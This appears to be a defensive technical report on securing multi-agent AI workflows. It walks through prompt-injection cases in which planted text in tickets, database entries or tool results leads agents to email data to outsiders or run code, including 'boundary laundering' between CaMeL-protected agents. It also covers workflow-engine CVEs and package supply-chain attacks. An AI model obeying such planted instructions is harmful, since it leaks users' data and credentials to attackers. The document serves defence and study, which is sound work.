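In one AutoGen set-up, the agents took turns in a fixed order. This was no safer than the two set-ups in which a coordinator chose the next agent. For the malicious web page, the attack success rate averaged across models was 77% with the fixed order, against 67% and 70% with the coordinators. This is probably because the agent that runs code had a turn in every round and could see part of what the others had written. Microsoft's router is safer in this respect because a technical question never reaches the billing agent.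 A fixed order protects a tool only if it keeps untrusted text away from the agent that has the tool.

Newer models resist such attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the AgentDojo benchmark to teams of two to four specialised agents under a coordinator, with 949 attack cases for each model. Without extra defences, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model they target, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as proof of immunity. Triedman and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk for a desk that runs on a current model, but the route they found, through reports that agents trust, doesn't depend on the age of the model.

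### What several agents do to the odds

Suppose five agents each read a ticket that contains an injection, and each independently has a 2% chance of obeying it. The chance that all five ignore it is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one obeys is about 9.6%. If any one of them can cause the damage by itself, dividing the work among five agents makes the company's risk nearly five times as high as it would be with a single agent.

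If the damage requires two particular agents to fail, such as one that proposes a refund and a second that must confirm it, the chance is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. So adding agents can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether one failure is enough to cause the damage.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studies an open-source agent system that runs on the user's own machine. When the system carried out any action that at least one agent proposed, an attack succeeded with a probability of 24% against one agent and 86% against seven. The formula gives 85% for seven agents that fail independently, so the rise is about as large as expected.

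Both calculations assume that agents fail independently, so one agent's failure on a text doesn't change the chance that another will fail on it. That is doubtful for agents that run on the same model, because a text that works on the model once may well work again. The table shows how the odds change if some attack texts work better than others. In every row, an agent obeys 2% of the time on average.

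| How well the attack texts work | At least one of five agents obeys | Two particular agents both obey |
|---|---|---|
| Every text works 2% of the time | 9.6% | 0.04% |
| One text in 20 works 40% of the time, the rest never | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| One text in 50 always works, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

Shared weaknesses make it less likely that at least one of the five agents fails, but they also make a checking agent much less useful. In the last row, the checker adds nothing, because every text that gets past the first agent also gets past the checker. An attacker who can test texts in advance will send the ones that work, so the average over all texts is a poor guide to the danger.

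Studies of ordinary mistakes support this doubt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. On any single question, one model's repeated answers varied almost independently around a shared error, so asking again didn't remove it. Different models also tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.65 once extreme cases had less weight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, particularly if they are accurate or related. Neither study tested injections, so neither provides a figure for the support desk, but they suggest that using a different model for the checking agent would help less than the 0.04% implies.

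*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents working in a fixed order: a researcher gathered information, a validator reviewed the task and an executor carried it out. The test used 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks in three rounds. When a document contained a forged approval, the validator never let an unsafe task through, but the forgery made it so cautious that it also blocked 59% of the safe tasks. An attacker who couldn't get a refund from a customer service system built this way could still stop it from helping customers.

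In a second attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything. Every unsafe task then ran, as the test's design guaranteed, except when the executor also checked a separate list of permitted actions, which blocked them all. A digital signature on the approval was no substitute for the list, because an attacker with the signing key could sign a forged approval. The list kept working because, like the payment system's checks on refunds, it didn't depend on any agent's judgement.

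### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designs are meant to prevent harm even when an injection fools a model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Each pattern gives up some usefulness for security. The table applies the patterns to the support desk.

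| Pattern | How it works at the support desk | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | The desk refuses requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens the ticket | The plan can't change in response to the ticket |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each ticket and returns only a number or a yes or no | The work must divide into independent pieces |
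| Dual LLM | One model reads tickets but has no tools; another has tools but handles the text only as a sealed variable | The model with tools can't base decisions on the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, and the program passes the ticket to models without tools | The model must write code for data it hasn't seen |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's request into a query, then deletes the request | The final answer can't take account of how the user put the question |

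None of these patterns gives complete protection. In plan-then-execute, planted text can change the contents of a tool call, though it can't add one. If the plan is to read a ticket and email a summary to a manager, an attacker can still write most of the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point out that harmless-looking commands can do harm when combined. An assistant that planned only to find and move files could still move a confidential file to a public folder. Context minimisation mainly protects against users who try to manipulate the agent, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

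The simplest of these ideas to build in a workflow is to keep tools away from the agent that reads untrusted text. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this with an email assistant. From 22,899 attack texts, they kept the 649 that had made a single agent send an unauthorised email. They split the work between a reader, which could only store a summary, and an actor, which could send email but never saw the original messages. Only two of the 649 attacks still succeeded. When they instead kept one agent and made it write its summary in a fixed JSON format, 92 succeeded, and when they combined both measures, none did.

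These results probably overstate the defences' effect a little. Models don't answer identically every time, so some of the 649 attacks would have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The split leaves the reader unable to act, but planted content can still reach the actor through a free-text summary. Such content appeared in 63.7% of the summaries in the full design, and Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks written to survive summarising.

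Restricting the output to types that can't contain a sentence closes this route. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the reading agent return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They also limit how many values it can return, so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers. The cost depends on how much of the task survives this translation:

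| Task | Tasks completed, without and with the restriction | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% and 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% and 91.0% | 63.0% and 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% and 45.0% | 98.9% and 0% |

The bug-fixing agent's performance dropped most because a bug report loses much of its meaning when reduced to a category and some line numbers, whereas a meeting request reduces easily to a list of possible times. Jacob and colleagues also note that an attacker can still supply false values. At the support desk, for example, a ticket might make the triage agent return someone else's charge number, so the payment system would have to check whose charge it is.

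A Foundry customer can set a JSON schema that describes the fields an agent's output must contain, but the schema helps only if the fields are narrow. The example in Microsoft's workflow guide has free-text fields, so an injected sentence would still fit the schema. For the support desk, `Category` should be a choice between "Billing", "Sales" and "Support", with the charge number as a separate whole number. The workflow should then start a new conversation for the billing agent instead of continuing the one that contains the ticket. According to Microsoft, the file in a C# workflow can also call a function directly, without an agent, so a simple refund for a duplicate charge needs no second model. A customer with an unusual complaint would still need a person or an agent that can read the full ticket.

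### When protected agents work together

A team of agents can be vulnerable even if each one follows one of these patterns. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied CaMeL, a 2025 design that combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A second model without tools processes untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Planted text can't add steps to the program, because the model that writes it never receives that text.

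The researchers connected three agents of this kind: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator both followed their original programs, as intended. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent then wrote a program with an extra step that sent the email.

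Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it crosses to the next. They also prove that a hierarchy of two or more agents can't guarantee that only trusted instructions determine its steps if at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can use the result of one call in the next.

Their solution splits every message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the AgentDojo-based benchmark, on average across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and in none with the split messages.

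CaMeL itself causes most of the loss in usefulness. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. Part of the loss occurs because the planning model must decide how to handle a tool's output before it arrives, so developers must describe the format of every tool's results in advance.

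Even when the messages are split, an attacker can still influence which of the planned branches runs. If the support workflow sends "Billing" and "Support" tickets down different branches, a ticket can affect that choice, so every branch has to be safe for tickets that don't belong there. The engine also has to treat the ticket's words purely as data when it evaluates the file's formulas, and whether it does depends on how well its developers wrote it.

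## Flaws in the engines that read workflow definitions

A workflow file is data to the person who writes it, a list of steps that a colleague can read and check. But the engine that runs the file is a program, which can have bugs. In 2025 and 2026, attackers exploited such bugs in several widely used engines without needing to trick a language model.

### What an engine does with a file

When an engine opens Microsoft's support router, it first parses the file, turning the text into a structure of steps and settings in memory. It looks up the agents that the file names, such as `BillingAgent`, which is stored in Foundry. Settings that begin with an equals sign, such as the router's test for "Billing", are formulas that the engine evaluates as the workflow runs. Microsoft uses Power Fx for these, a language much like spreadsheet formulas. Other steps can call a function in the customer's program,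 an MCP tool or a web address.

The engine needs credentials for this work. At the support desk, it might hold a key for the model, a login for the customer database and permission to request refunds. An attacker who takes over the engine can use all of these directly, so keeping tickets away from the billing agent no longer helps. The payment system's checks would still limit refunds, but the attacker could read every customer record the engine can reach.

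In expression injection, an engine evaluates text from an untrusted person as a formula. For example, a workflow might insert a customer's name into an email template and then evaluate the whole template. A customer who gives their name as `{2+3}` receives an email that begins "Dear 5". This is harmless, but if the formula language can also open files or start programs, the customer can do those things too. The term also covers formulas from people who are allowed to write them, if those formulas can escape the limits that the engine is supposed to impose.

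Deserialisation turns stored text back into objects that a program can use. For example, a loader that reads `retries: 3` in a YAML file produces the number 3. Some loaders also accept tags, which specify what kind of object to build. A tag for a date is harmless, but a tag for a function makes the loader build program code from the file's text. Deserialisation is unsafe when a loader does this with files from untrusted sources. A harmless test file could make such a loader write "hello" in the server's log as soon as it opened the file, before any workflow step ran.

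Some engines also run code from the file by design. In Langflow, a visual builder for agents, the boxes on the canvas contain Python code. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for teams of agents, had a type of workflow whose steps could run commands on the server. The safety of such an engine depends on who can give it a file.

### What attackers needed

The table covers eight flaws in four products that customers can run on their own servers: Langflow, PraisonAI, the automation platform n8n, and Flowise. Each flaw has a CVE number in a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Severity scores run from 0 to 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies must fix these by a deadline.

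| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Published | Severity | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | A network connection to the server | April 7, 2025 | 9.8 | On CISA's list since May 5, 2025 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | A network connection to the server | March 20, 2026 | 9.8 | On CISA's list since March 25, 2026 |
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-39890 | A network connection to the server | April 8, 2026 | 9.8 | Demonstration only, as of April 9, 2026 |
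| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | A network connection to the server | May 11, 2026 | 7.3 | Scans within four hours |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | An access token | September 22, 2025 | 10 | Reported in April 2026, but not then on CISA's list |
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | An account that can edit workflows | December 19, 2025 | 10 | On CISA's list since March 11, 2026 |
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-40288 | A way to supply or change a workflow file | April 14, 2026 | 9.8 | None in its public record |
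| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 | A public form connected to a workflow | January 7, 2026 | 10 | None as of January 8, 2026 |

### Servers that asked for no login

Langflow's server has a function that checks the code in a box on the canvas. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-3248*, anyone who could reach an older server could use this function to run their own code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) classifies the cause as missing authentication. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw by requiring a login.

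The 2026 flaw involved workflows that an owner had made public so that visitors could run them without an account. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* explains that the function for building a public workflow also accepted a replacement definition from the visitor. If a visitor sent one, Langflow used it in place of the stored workflow and ran its Python code without a sandbox. Briefly's *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* traces both flaws to the same line of code. The 2025 fix required a login on one route to that line but not on another. Requiring a login on the second route would not work, because the function was meant for visitors without accounts. Briefly instead suggests that the public function stop accepting definitions altogether.

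Attacks on Langflow began about 20 hours after the advisory appeared, although nobody had published a working exploit, according to the security companies Endor Labs and Sysdig. Particle News' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline* cites both companies and adds that the attackers took configuration and database files containing keys.

By late August 2026, CISA's list contained six Langflow flaws, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through another on September 1. On October 28 IBM, which makes Langflow, disclosed two more that required no login, both with a severity of 9.8. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that they affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, so companies that had installed the spring fix were vulnerable again, and that IBM's only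 remedy was an update to 1.13.0.

PraisonAI's missing login did less damage by itself. Clark, head of threat research at Sysdig, explains in *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) that an old server program in the package had its login switched off in the code. Anyone who could reach the server could list its agents and start the owner's workflow. The server ignored the caller's message, so an attacker could repeat the workflow but couldn't change it. At the support desk, an attacker could run up the bill for model calls, or send the same email hundreds of times if the workflow ends by sending one.

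The Hacker News (2026) reported attempts to exploit this flaw within four hours. However, Sysdig's own data show that a scanner reached its monitoring systems 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory and requested the list of agents, but did not start a workflow. Clark interprets this as a check for vulnerable servers, with any attack to come later from other tools.

Another PraisonAI flaw is a typical case of unsafe deserialisation. An attacker could run code on the server by uploading an agent definition. MITRE's *PraisonAI Affected by Remote Code Execution via YAML Deserialization* (2026) attributes the flaw to a loader in which the developers had left dangerous tags enabled, including the one for functions.

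### Permission to edit a workflow

An employee who can edit one workflow should control only that workflow. The flaw CVE-2025-68613 removed this limit in n8n. People who build n8n workflows write expressions in the settings of each step, and the engine evaluated some of them without properly isolating them from the program the engine runs in. According to MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), an attacker with an ordinary account could run any code with n8n's own privileges, and might be able to read sensitive data and change other workflows.

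Attackers exploited the flaw even though they needed an account to do so. CISA added it to its list almost three months after the fix appeared, and NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* links to a report by the security company Akamai on Zerobot, malware that targets n8n.

Flowise's flaw was in a settings field for connecting an MCP server. The engine was supposed to read the field as a list of settings, but MITRE's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* (2025) explains that it passed the text to a JavaScript function that runs text as code. The official score of 10 is based on an attacker who has no login. However, the advisory text reproduced in Corgea's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* says that an attacker needs an API token, a key that programs use in place of a password, so the score seems somewhat too high. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-59528* (2026), an entry by Luxembourg's computer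 incident response centre, records successful exploitation, based on a single public report.

In the second PraisonAI entry from April, CVE-2026-40288, the engine ran the commands in a workflow file without asking anyone, so an attacker did not need to trick the parser. OSV's *CVE-2026-40288* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, identifies the danger as greatest in shared code repositories, automated build systems and servers shared by several customers, because several people can influence the file there. The severity score of 9.8 again assumes that the attacker starts with no access, although in practice they would first have to get a file to the engine.

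### Input that the workflow reads

An outsider who can only send in a ticket has the least access, and the n8n flaw CVE-2026-21858 comes closest to this case. n8n can start a workflow when a visitor submits a web form. Hive Pro's *Ni8mare in n8n* explains that the engine didn't properly check what type of data a submission contained, so an attacker could submit the path of a file on the server in place of an upload, and the workflow would treat that file as the visitor's attachment.

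SecurityWeek reports a warning from Cyera, the company whose researchers found the flaw, that attackers could take over servers. The official description in NVD's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026) is narrower. It states that certain form-based workflows could give an outsider access to files, and that any further compromise depended on how the owner had set up the server. Both accounts can be true, because a stolen file may contain keys that let the attacker log in and edit workflows.

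Hive Pro estimates that 100,000 n8n servers were reachable from the internet. Intelligibberish's *Ni8mare* (2026) cites a scan by the company Censys that found more than 26,000 still exposed. Both figures probably overstate how many servers an attacker could have used, because neither counts only servers with a form of the vulnerable type. CISA had noted no exploitation by the day after publication, according to MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026).

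Even this attack required control over the technical details of a web request, which someone who writes an email doesn't have. None of the eight flaws would have let text in an emailed ticket run code on the engine. A later flaw in Langflow came closer. Langflow's built-in assistant uses a language model to write code for new boxes, and KIberblick lists an October flaw, with a severity of 8.8, that let a user get the assistant to write and submit code containing operating system commands. The user needed an account, though one with few rights was enough. The same design would be dangerous if the assistant also read tickets, because a sentence planted in a ticket could become code that the engine runs.

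### Engines that a cloud provider runs

A provider's engine also parses definitions, evaluates expressions and holds credentials, so it can have the same kinds of mistake. The record of these four products is better evidence about that engine for some kinds of mistake than for others.

Missing logins and late updates carry over least to cloud platforms. A cloud platform normally puts its engine behind the same sign-in as its other services, and the provider can update all its servers without waiting for thousands of customers to do it. This would have prevented much of the harm in the table. n8n released its fix for the form flaw in November 2025, about two months before the details became public, so the owners of any servers still exposed after that hadn't installed it.

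Faults in evaluating expressions or loading files may matter more on a shared platform. Only employees can edit workflows on a company's own n8n server, but anyone with a subscription to a cloud platform can write a definition and have the provider's engine read it. An attacker can therefore get the required permission to edit a workflow by subscribing. If they broke out of the engine, their access would depend on how well the provider separates its customers.

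Customers can't examine a closed cloud engine. Researchers can read the source code of Langflow or PraisonAI and publish what they find, which is one reason these products have so many published flaws. A shorter list for a closed engine is weak evidence that it is safer. CISA tells agencies to apply the vendor's fix or, if there isn't one, to stop using the product. Customers of a cloud engine can't apply a fix themselves, but they can stop using the engine. They can also ask the provider what its expression language can do, whether it runs each customer's workflows separately, and how it would tell them about a break-in.

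Foundry customers who keep their workflow files after the product's retirement will have to run and patch the engine themselves. Microsoft's Python example loads the YAML file from its own disk. It has no web editor and doesn't accept definitions from the network unless a developer adds that feature, so it lacks the openings that attackers used in Langflow.

### Controls on the engine

The strongest protection against expression injection is a language that has no commands for dangerous actions, such as opening a file or starting a program. The support router's formulas only have to compare values and test whether a field is empty. If the language allows nothing more, an attacker's formula can at worst produce a wrong value, which might still send a ticket down the wrong branch.

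The alternative is to allow a full programming language and filter out dangerous code. This has worked badly, since a filter has to recognise every dangerous way of writing a command, and a programming language allows a great many. PraisonAI later checked the scripts in workflow files before running them, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61438* describes a flaw that let commands past the check. Flowise restricted the settings of its custom MCP servers, but NVD's *CVE-2026-56274* (2026) records that incomplete checks let a user with any type of account run commands. Langflow has a setting that turns off custom components, but in August 2026 IBM disclosed that a user could bypass it through an expression in a workflow template, as Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports.

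A schema check compares a definition with a list of permitted fields, types and values before the engine acts on it. For the support router, the schema would allow steps that call one of the four named agents and conditions on the category, and reject everything else, including a step that calls a web address. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-57125* shows why unexpected fields matter. In that PraisonAI flaw, a stranger could approve a dangerous tool by submitting a workflow with a field that marked the tool as already approved.

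The schema check has to come after a safe loader has read the file, because an unsafe loader may run code before the check starts. For the PraisonAI loader, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-462* (2026) recommends first disabling tags that can execute code, then adding validation and restricting uploads to trusted users. A schema also can't help if the engine misuses a permitted value. The attack on Flowise, for example, was text in a settings field that was supposed to contain text.

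A company can shut out the largest group of attackers by keeping the editor and the engine's management functions off the public internet. Clark advises PraisonAI users to accept connections to the server only from the same machine or a private network, and warns that the sample deployment file accepts them from anywhere, with the login off. If customers need a web form, the company can host it separately and pass the contents to the engine as plain fields. To reduce the risk from employees, n8n advised, as a temporary measure, letting only fully trusted people create or edit workflows and running the engine with few operating system privileges and limited network access.

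Keys should be stored separately because attackers stole them from Langflow. If the configuration file holds the keys for the payment system and the model, an attacker can steal them through a flaw that only allows reading files. A separate secrets store provides each key when a step needs it and logs the request. An attacker who can run code inside the engine can still make the same requests, but the store will log them and can refuse requests for keys the workflow doesn't need.

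CrowdSec describes a Langflow flaw that exposed the key the server uses to sign login tokens. It recommends replacing the key after updating, because someone who copied the old one could otherwise keep forging logins on the patched server. Langflow had already fixed the flaw in version 1.7.1 when CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses try to exploit it from August 19 to 31, 2026.

Companies need to patch quickly, but attacks often begin before they can. CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to fix the 2026 Langflow flaw, and the first attacks came within a day. Companies also have to check which flaws an update fixes. n8n 1.121.0 fixed the flaw in its web forms, but the expression flaw remained until 1.121.1. Owners have more time to patch a server that only employees can reach, because most of the people scanning for a new flaw can't connect to it.

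## The code and dependencies inside a hosted agent

The customer writes or chooses the software in a hosted agent, including the harness and its libraries, whereas the provider supplies this software for declarative and workflow agents. Microsoft therefore tells Foundry customers, "Treat a hosted agent like production application code." A team that follows this advice reviews every code change, knows which packages the agent contains and replaces any with known flaws.

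### From source code to endpoint

Suppose the company rebuilds its support desk as a hosted agent in Python. The source folder contains the program, a list of the packages it needs and a Dockerfile, which lists the steps for building the container image. The Dockerfile starts from a base image, a ready-made set of operating system files that usually includes Python. It then installs the packages and copies in the program.

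The team pushes the finished image to a registry, a storage service for images. When the team deploys the agent, Foundry pulls the image, starts a container from it, gives the agent its own account and opens an endpoint, the web address that receives requests. The single command `azd deploy` packages, pushes and deploys the agent, so a developer can complete all these stages without looking at any of them.

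| Stage | What an attacker could alter or read | Who has to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and package list | Delete a check such as the refund limit | Customer |
| Packages and base image | Publish a harmful version that the build installs | Customer, who chooses the versions |
| Build | Read the keys on the build machine | Customer, or the provider if it runs the build |
| Registry | Replace the image, or download it and search it for secrets | Customer for access rights, provider for the registry itself |
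| Deployment | Deploy a different image or read the agent's settings | Customer for access rights, provider for the deployment service |
| Endpoint and container | Send requests that exploit the agent's code | Customer for the code, provider for the machines |

The sample code in Microsoft's *What are hosted agents?* identifies the image by a tag, a label such as "v2". Anyone who can write to the registry may be able to move a tag to another image. Foundry saves each version of an agent as an unchangeable snapshot that includes the image, so moving the tag should not affect existing versions. But the next version made from that tag would contain the attacker's image. A team can detect the swap by recording the image's digest, a hash of its contents, after the build and checking that it still matches before deployment. Foundry needs only read access to the registry, so the build system's write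 credential is the more important one to protect.

Microsoft's *What's New in Hosted Agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) describes a preview in which developers can upload a zip file of source code instead of a container image, and Foundry installs the packages. This moves the installation to Microsoft's machines, but the customer still chooses the packages. Microsoft also states that customers who use other companies' code or servers with a hosted agent do so at their own risk.

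Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore divides the work in much the same way. The customer supplies the code, usually as a container image in Amazon's registry, and a role that determines what the agent may do in the customer's cloud account. Amazon runs the container. A company that moved its support desk from Foundry to AgentCore would get different machines and a different account system but still have to patch the same Python packages.

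### The developer's own request handling

Foundry has two main protocols for sending requests to a hosted agent. With Responses, Microsoft defines the format and keeps the conversation history. With Invocations, the developer defines the format and can write the function that handles each request. The support desk would need Invocations if the ticket system automatically sent each new ticket to the agent in a format the company couldn't change.

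A custom handler in Microsoft's documentation checks only that the request contains a message before passing it to the agent. This is enough for a demonstration, but a handler for real tickets should also limit their size and reject fields it doesn't expect. It should take the employee's identity from the sign-in. If it read the employee's name from the request body, anyone allowed to call the agent could claim to be a manager with a higher refund limit, without having to trick the model.

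Foundry can also check messages for harmful content before they reach the agent's code and check answers before users see them. Microsoft introduced this filter for hosted agents as a preview in June 2026 and says it evaluates users' prompts and the agent's responses. A ticket that the program fetches during a task is neither, so the developer shouldn't assume that the filter has examined it.

### LangChain and the marker in the data

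LangChain is a widely used open-source library for building agents. In December 2025, its developers disclosed CVE-2025-68664, a flaw with a severity score of 9.3. Cyata, the security company whose researcher reported it, stresses that the flaw was in LangChain's core package, not an optional add-on.

LangChain sometimes converts its objects, such as messages, to text and later rebuilds them. A reserved key, `lc`, marks text that represents one of these objects. When ordinary data contained the same key, the saving function failed to label it as plain data, so the loading function mistook it for a LangChain object. One type of object stands for a secret, and the loader would fill it in from an environment variable. Environment variables are named settings that the operating system passes to a program, and many programs receive their passwords and access keys through them.

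According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), the data most commonly arrives in extra fields in a model's reply, which an attacker can influence through prompt injection. At the support desk, a planted sentence in a ticket could lead the model to produce such a field. If the program then saved and reloaded the reply, the key for the payment system could end up in the agent's data. The attacker would still need a way to get the key out, such as an answer that displayed the field. An attacker could also use the flaw to make the program create other objects from LangChain's own packages, some of which open network connections when created.

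The PraisonAI loader described earlier was dangerous because strangers could give it files. The LangChain flaw affected even applications that loaded only text they had saved themselves. However, it affected only applications that used certain functions, such as the older version of LangChain's event streaming. The newer version wasn't vulnerable.

According to Microsoft, versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the core package contain the fix. The saving function now labels the data correctly. The developers also changed the loader's defaults, so it no longer reads secrets from environment variables and accepts only objects on an approved list. These defaults would have prevented the theft of keys even with the original mistake.

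### Semantic Kernel and trusted tool calls

Semantic Kernel, an open-source Microsoft library, is one of the frameworks Foundry customers can use in a hosted agent. Microsoft (2026) explained in May how its researchers had used two flaws in the library to turn prompt injection into code execution.

To demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The library inserted this value into a line of Python and evaluated the line to filter the hotels, which made expression injection possible. A single prompt made the model supply a value containing code, which started the calculator program on the researchers' computer.

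The library's developers had blocked a list of risky names, but the researchers got past the check with names that weren't on it. The repaired filter relies mainly on a list of permitted operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and rejects others. The flaw affected agents that used a Python release of the library older than 1.39.4 and searched an in-memory data store with the default filter.

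The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in the .NET edition. A plugin let agents run Python code in a separate cloud sandbox, and a helper function copied files from the sandbox to the computer running the agent. The developers had accidentally labelled this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where to save the file. An injected prompt could have the agent write a script in the sandbox and copy it to the Windows folder whose programs start when a user signs in, even though the sandbox itself worked as intended. Action1's *CVE-2026-25592* gives the severity as 10.

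Foundry runs hosted agents on Linux, so that folder wouldn't exist. An attacker who can write files might still replace part of the agent's program, though. Version 1.71.0 removed the label and added a check on file locations. The function that uploads files to the sandbox had a similar fault, which could expose keys stored on the host. Microsoft made the new upload protection optional, so developers who use the function have to turn it on.

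In both cases, the model produced a well-formed tool call and the library used its contents without validating them. Microsoft advises developers to treat every parameter that a model can influence as input from an attacker. A provider can patch such a flaw in its own harness, but each team with a hosted agent has to find out about it and update its own image.

### The poisoned release of Agent Framework

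On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's `agent-framework` package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC, version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later, and both were gone by about 21:30.

Each version installed a small file that Python processes whenever it starts, so running any Python program in the same environment set off the malware, even if the program didn't use the package. The malware searched environment variables for names containing words such as "token" or "password", read the variables of up to 300 other processes, and collected up to 60 credential files, or 80 in the later version. It also requested access tokens for 12 services from Azure. The legitimate core of the framework was still there, so applications kept working normally.

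The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 240 an hour. The attacker collected the results through a free web service that captured at most 50 submissions, according to Read. The theft was small for such a popular package, but a single submission could contain working keys to a company's cloud account. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that attempts to obtain tokens don't prove that Azure issued any, and that one type of request contained an error that would have made it fail.

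Reviewing the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the malicious code, because it was never in the main branch. Read concludes that the attacker may have uploaded the package directly to PyPI. KBY Technologies points out that the attacker could still publish 1.26.2 after the clean version had replaced 1.26.1, so removing the bad release hadn't ended the attacker's access.

Microsoft confirmed the unauthorised releases on November 25, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), and said the framework's other packages were unaffected. It told customers to rebuild affected environments and replace any credentials that might have leaked. Rebuilding matters for hosted agents because an image built that evening would still contain the malware after PyPI had removed it, and every container started from that image would run it.

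### Where to keep secrets

Microsoft tells customers not to put secrets in container images or environment variables. An image consists of layers, and each Dockerfile instruction that changes files adds one. If one instruction copies in a file of passwords and a later one deletes it, the running agent can't access the file, but it remains in the earlier layer, where anyone who can download the image can recover it.

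Environment variables keep a key out of the image, but every library in the program can read them, as the LangChain flaw and the November malware show. In Foundry, these variables can't change within a version of an agent, so a team that replaces a leaked key also has to create a new version. Foundry itself uses environment variables for settings such as the project's address and the model's name, but the rule is meant for values that would give an attacker access.

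The alternative is a managed secret store such as Microsoft's Key Vault, which works like the separate store for a workflow engine's keys. The program identifies itself to the store with the agent's own account, and it needs no stored key for services that accept that account. With this setup, a copy of the image contains no keys, but malicious code in the running container can still request them. The November malware sought tokens for 12 services, including Key Vault.

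### Controls on packages and images

Pinning means specifying an exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages depend on. A build with pinned versions would have kept using `agent-framework` 1.26.0 on November 17. Adding a hash of each file makes the installer reject a file that someone has changed without changing the version number.

In an earlier attack, on March 24, 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling different companies' models, were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM (2026). METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice reproducing the developers' statement, says that users of the official container image weren't affected because that image pins its packages.

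Pinned packages also keep their old flaws until somebody updates them. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days before adopting an ordinary release but install security fixes at once. Both malicious releases disappeared within an hour, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them. Delaying a fix that long can be dangerous, since attackers exploited Langflow within a day of an announcement.

A scanner compares the packages in an image with lists of known flaws. Microsoft's cloud scanner, for example, can find containers with a vulnerable LangChain core. But no list included the November malware in its first minutes, so a scanner that relied on such lists would have missed it. Scanners are also dependencies. LiteLLM's developers believe their attacker got in through Trivy, a scanner in their build system. They have since rebuilt the release system with isolated environments. LiteLLM's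 *Security Update* (2026) reports that they also published checksums for the releases they had audited.

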